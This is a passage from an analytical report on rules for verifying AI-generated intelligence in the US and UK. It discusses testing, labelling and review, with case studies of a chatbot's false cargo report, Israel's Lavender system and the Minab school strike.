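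Most of the directive, including the labelling rule, doesn't apply to free public chatbots that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. A separate ODNI standard from December 2024 fills part of this gap. Federal News Network reported that it covers how intelligence officers must cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems when they use open sources. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, a guide from the software vendor Babel Street, gives an example citation that names the chatbot and quotes the whole prompt. A reader can then enter the same prompt, but may get a different answer.

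The legal basis of ICD 505 is now unsettled. ODNI based the directive's risk rules on National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, and on a companion framework. The June memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum and "associated guidance". ICD 505 does not automatically lapse, because it is also based on statutes and an older executive order. But it directs agencies to assess AI's impact in line with a document that is no longer in force. Other officials had until 3 September to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems.

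Congress wrote some duties into law, so a president can't repeal them by memorandum. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, the intelligence community's chief AI officer must set testing standards based on risk, and the Director of National Intelligence must review AI policies every year.

In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, announced a pilot programme to accredit AI models, using a common framework to evaluate how developers built a model and how robust it is. The announcement gave no pass mark. Accreditation is easier for software that finds ships in photographs than for a model that writes assessments, because testers can count the ships themselves and compare the results.

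### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires confidence in a system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", so it gives no general reliability figure or "dependability scale". Each project must set performance targets for a stated context and show that its AI meets them, with more certainty where failure would be more serious. If the AI assists or replaces people, the project must consider whether the existing targets still make sense. If they do, the project may only have to show that the AI performs at least as well overall as the old method.

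This is close to a threshold based on consequences, and better than applying one percentage to every task. But like any comparison with people, it is limited because agencies seldom know how accurate their analysts are.

Documents, images and other products made with AI must disclose its use. The ministry followed its own rule in JSP 936, where a note says that people and AI worked together on the foreword and cover page and that humans alone wrote the rest. The note does not identify which sentences on those pages AI helped with.

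Other provisions address known ways that checking fails. The ministry warns that credible but wrong output from language models may lead people to make poor decisions. When AI advises someone, the project should identify other sources of the same information and where those sources came from. A separate team should verify a model's performance on data its developers did not use. Ordinary office tools are exempt if what they produce carries little risk, but their users are still responsible for checking the output.

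In practice, projects may fall short of these requirements. The ministry calls JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state" and says many of the supporting tools are still in development. The second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not generally available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page produced with the ministry's research laboratory. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the first part.

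| | Testing | Human review | Label on AI content | Accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon strategy | A board can waive it unless a statute requires it | No rule | No rule | None |
| White House memorandum | Required, with standard methods to follow | No rule on checking output | No rule | None |
| ICD 505 | Continual or periodic | Staff must be able to reject findings | Required, with exceptions | None |
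| JSP 936 | Against targets set for each use | Depends on the context | Required | None |

The right figure depends on the use, so what the last column shows is not a fault in itself. But the American rules don't clearly require anyone to choose a figure for each use and write it down. ICD 505 already requires every agency to have a process for deciding whether an AI system suits a given use, and the agency could record the figure as part of that process.

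### Whether testing has been weakened

Hegseth defends the change in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, saying the department now treats barriers such as test and evaluation "as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He has a point, because making analysts wait two years for a useful tool to be approved also does harm, through the reports they miss in the meantime.

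Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon has not built up its ability to evaluate the AI it now adopts so quickly. On 1 May it increased the number of approved suppliers of advanced AI models on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. They add that skipping tests could slow adoption, because soldiers will avoid a system whose failures nobody has identified.

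If each of the eight companies released a new model every two months, the Pentagon would have to test four a month to keep up. At three analysts per model, this would take twelve people for one task, or 120 for ten equally demanding tasks. A department of three million can spare that many people, but the testing won't happen unless someone is responsible for it.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the June memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor funds the work. They are mostly right. The White House named officials to write the testing methods, but it did not say who must run the tests and provided no money for them. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the one-month deadline for new models to the memorandum, but that deadline comes from the January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text.

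Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) also describes a shift from cautious governance to speed of adoption. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the White House pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy, which is a separate concern from false claims in reports.

The safeguards are weaker on paper, because a board can now waive tests that it could not waive before. The strategy and the memorandum don't show how often the board has done so, or whether it has waived tests for any tool for intelligence analysts. A published count of the Pentagon's waivers could settle much of this dispute.

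### Two proposals for analysts

Pfaff, who teaches at the National Intelligence University, argued in June 2026 that current rules leave basic questions unanswered, such as how to validate a machine's judgement. She wants analysts to separate the AI's contributions from their own and describe the prompts they used. The commander could then see that a model wrote the paragraph about fuel, and a reviewer could start there, whereas a label on the whole report would show only that AI was involved. Separating the contributions becomes difficult when an analyst has rewritten half of that paragraph, or when a model has tidied the analyst's own prose.

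She also proposes audit logs, validation steps and reviews of cases in which AI-derived judgements led to mistakes. The logs are probably the most useful for the effort, since software can keep them automatically. Without a record of which claims a machine wrote, an agency can't sample them at random or work out how often they are wrong.

She also suggests requiring devil's advocacy and other forms of dissent, combining several models with human judgement, and training analysts in AI's limitations. The last two have less experimental support, because different models share many of their mistakes and simple training does not eliminate automation bias.

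Three former intelligence officers, writing in The Cipher Brief, suggest managing a model like a human source. Two of them once ran brilliant agents. Senior analysts loved the agents' reports, which checked out for months, but both agents had learned what their handlers wanted to hear and filled the gaps in their knowledge with plausible guesses.

The officers would begin by asking about a model's record on the specific task, where it tends to invent things, how recent its information is and whether it admits ignorance. They would then give it small, separate questions, and ask what a sceptic would weigh against a recommendation instead of asking what to do. Afterwards the analyst would record

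- the question he needed to answer
- the exact prompt
- the output
- which parts were reliable, uncertain or unsupported
- what he himself believed
- what he did about it
- whether the analysis later held up.

They say that organisations most often skip the last entry, although it is the one that would show an agency how often a model is right on real work. If each record takes five minutes, an analyst who asks twelve questions a day would spend an hour a day on records, so an agency might require them only for questions that affect a judgement.

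The officers would also stop using a model, as they would an agent, if its reliability fell below a threshold, if someone might have compromised it, or if it cost more than it was worth. They say that asking what would disconfirm an answer catches more errors than any amount of AI policy, but this is less convincing because they offer no measurements. The habit itself has some support, since asking people about a draft's assumptions reduced over-reliance in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues.

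Comparing a model to an agent can also mislead, because an agent inside the brigade may know something that nobody else does, while a model summarising twelve reports adds no new evidence. If an analyst lists the model as a source beside the intercept it summarised, the commander will think he has two sources when he has one. But a model is easier to test than an agent, because an agency can ask it thousands of questions with known answers.

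### The report on the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September. CNN's sources are unnamed, and no official account confirms the story. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Ynetnews and The Indian Express both retell CNN's report, so they do not independently confirm it.

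According to Ynetnews, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The information came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined classified intercepts with open sources and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

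The military prepared to intercept the ship. Four sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake. The Indian Express reported that more experienced analysts caught the error by checking the underlying information. One source called the report "entirely false", though CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

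| Stage | Check that could have caught the error | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the chatbot | Test it on cargo that specialists have already identified | CNN could not establish whether it was a commercial or a government tool |
| Reading its answer | Compare the answer with the manifest and ask a weapons specialist | The analyst accepted the answer |
| Formatting the report | Compare the new text with the original evidence | The analyst used AI for this step too |
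| Circulating it | Have a second analyst review it | It is unclear whether anyone did |
| Receiving it | Read a label saying that AI had identified the cargo | Officials found out about the AI only when they looked again |
| Planning the boarding | Ask for the evidence behind the report | Officials did this at the last moment and found the error |

Checking the manifest might not have been enough to expose the mistake. If it listed a particular alloy or pump, for example, the chatbot could have copied the item correctly but been wrong about its use. An analyst who opened the manifest would then have found the same wording, and only someone who knew what such parts are for could have rejected the conclusion.

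Even a slow check by a specialist would have been worthwhile. Suppose it took eight hours and caught 80% of errors, and the chatbot got only 1% of such identifications wrong. On average, the check would save more work than it took if an undetected error wasted more than 1,000 hours. An operation involving 200 people uses that much in five hours, and that excludes the risk of a clash with China. The actual check must have been fairly quick, because officials finished it before anyone boarded.

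The format mattered because military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. Until recently, a report in the standard format was at least weak evidence that a trained person had spent some time on it. Now a chatbot can put an unchecked finding into that format in seconds. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer unformatted, more readers would probably have asked where it came from.

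Existing rules may not have required a label. Special Operations Command is a military command, not one of the 18 intelligence agencies, so ICD 505 may not have applied to its analyst. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules defines how people must verify AI-generated information before using it in an operation. An approved tool might not have prevented the error. A former senior official said the government's internal tools aren't always fundamentally different from commercial ones.

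One source said there had been other such errors since the tools became common. Veteran officials also told CNN that AI adds to the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. These are impressions, from which no error rate can be calculated. The public is more likely to hear about errors that were caught, since uncaught ones may still look like good intelligence.

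### Lavender

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024 that Israel had used a system called Lavender to choose people to bomb in Gaza. He based the story on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender (which is not a language model) scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak it had marked about 37,000 of them as suspects.

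The officers said staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found the system was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved the system for wide use. Before authorising a strike, an officer might spend about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli military denied this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement from public evidence, because the sources are anonymous and the military has not released its records.

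If the officers' figures are right, an error rate of 10% among 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. But that rate is an estimate from a sample. If the sample had 300 names, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 14%. The result also depends on who counted as a militant and how well the staff could judge that.

The 20-second review would have done little to reduce these errors. Confirming that a target is male can catch a woman whom the system marked by mistake, but it can't distinguish a militant from a male civilian, so the catch rate, d, would be close to zero for wrongly marked men. Reviewing all 37,000 names at that speed would take one person about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At four minutes each it would take about 2,500 hours, and the extra time would help only if the officer looked at evidence about what each target did.

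Sampling was a sensible way to estimate the error rate. By the officers' account, the army failed afterwards, when it accepted a one-in-ten error rate for a use in which each error could kill someone, and kept only a check that could not find most of those errors.

### The school in Minab

In late February 2026, a missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. US investigators thought American forces were likely responsible. American records still listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises reporting on the investigation, mainly by the Los Angeles Times.

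An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. According to the New York Times, the images used for the strike were seven years old.

The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering information by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticised the system in 2020. The military also has an optional process, called target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear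 whether anyone vetted the intelligence on the school.

AI's part is also unclear. Earlier reports said that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Palantir's Maven targeting system, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The Decoder's article does not establish that Claude suggested this building, ranked it or summarised the file on it. AI might have contributed indirectly, by producing targets faster than people could check them. If vetting one target takes half an hour, vetting 1,000 would take 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock for a day. But the military could have vetted a building already in its database long before the war.

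People could have made most of the reported failures without a language model. An analyst recorded the change, but for seven years the organisation failed to connect the note with the target. Any comparison between analysts and AI should include such failures, because critics often compare a model's mistakes with an ideal manual process. A program that searched every database for mentions of the building might have found the note in seconds, and a person could have checked it in minutes. Some targeting experts suggest comparing targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancies to a person.

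A model connected only to the official database would have missed the note too. It might have called the building a naval facility and cited the entry accurately, and an analyst who checked the claim against that entry would have approved it. To prevent this, the military would have to link its databases and have someone compare old entries with recent images. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.
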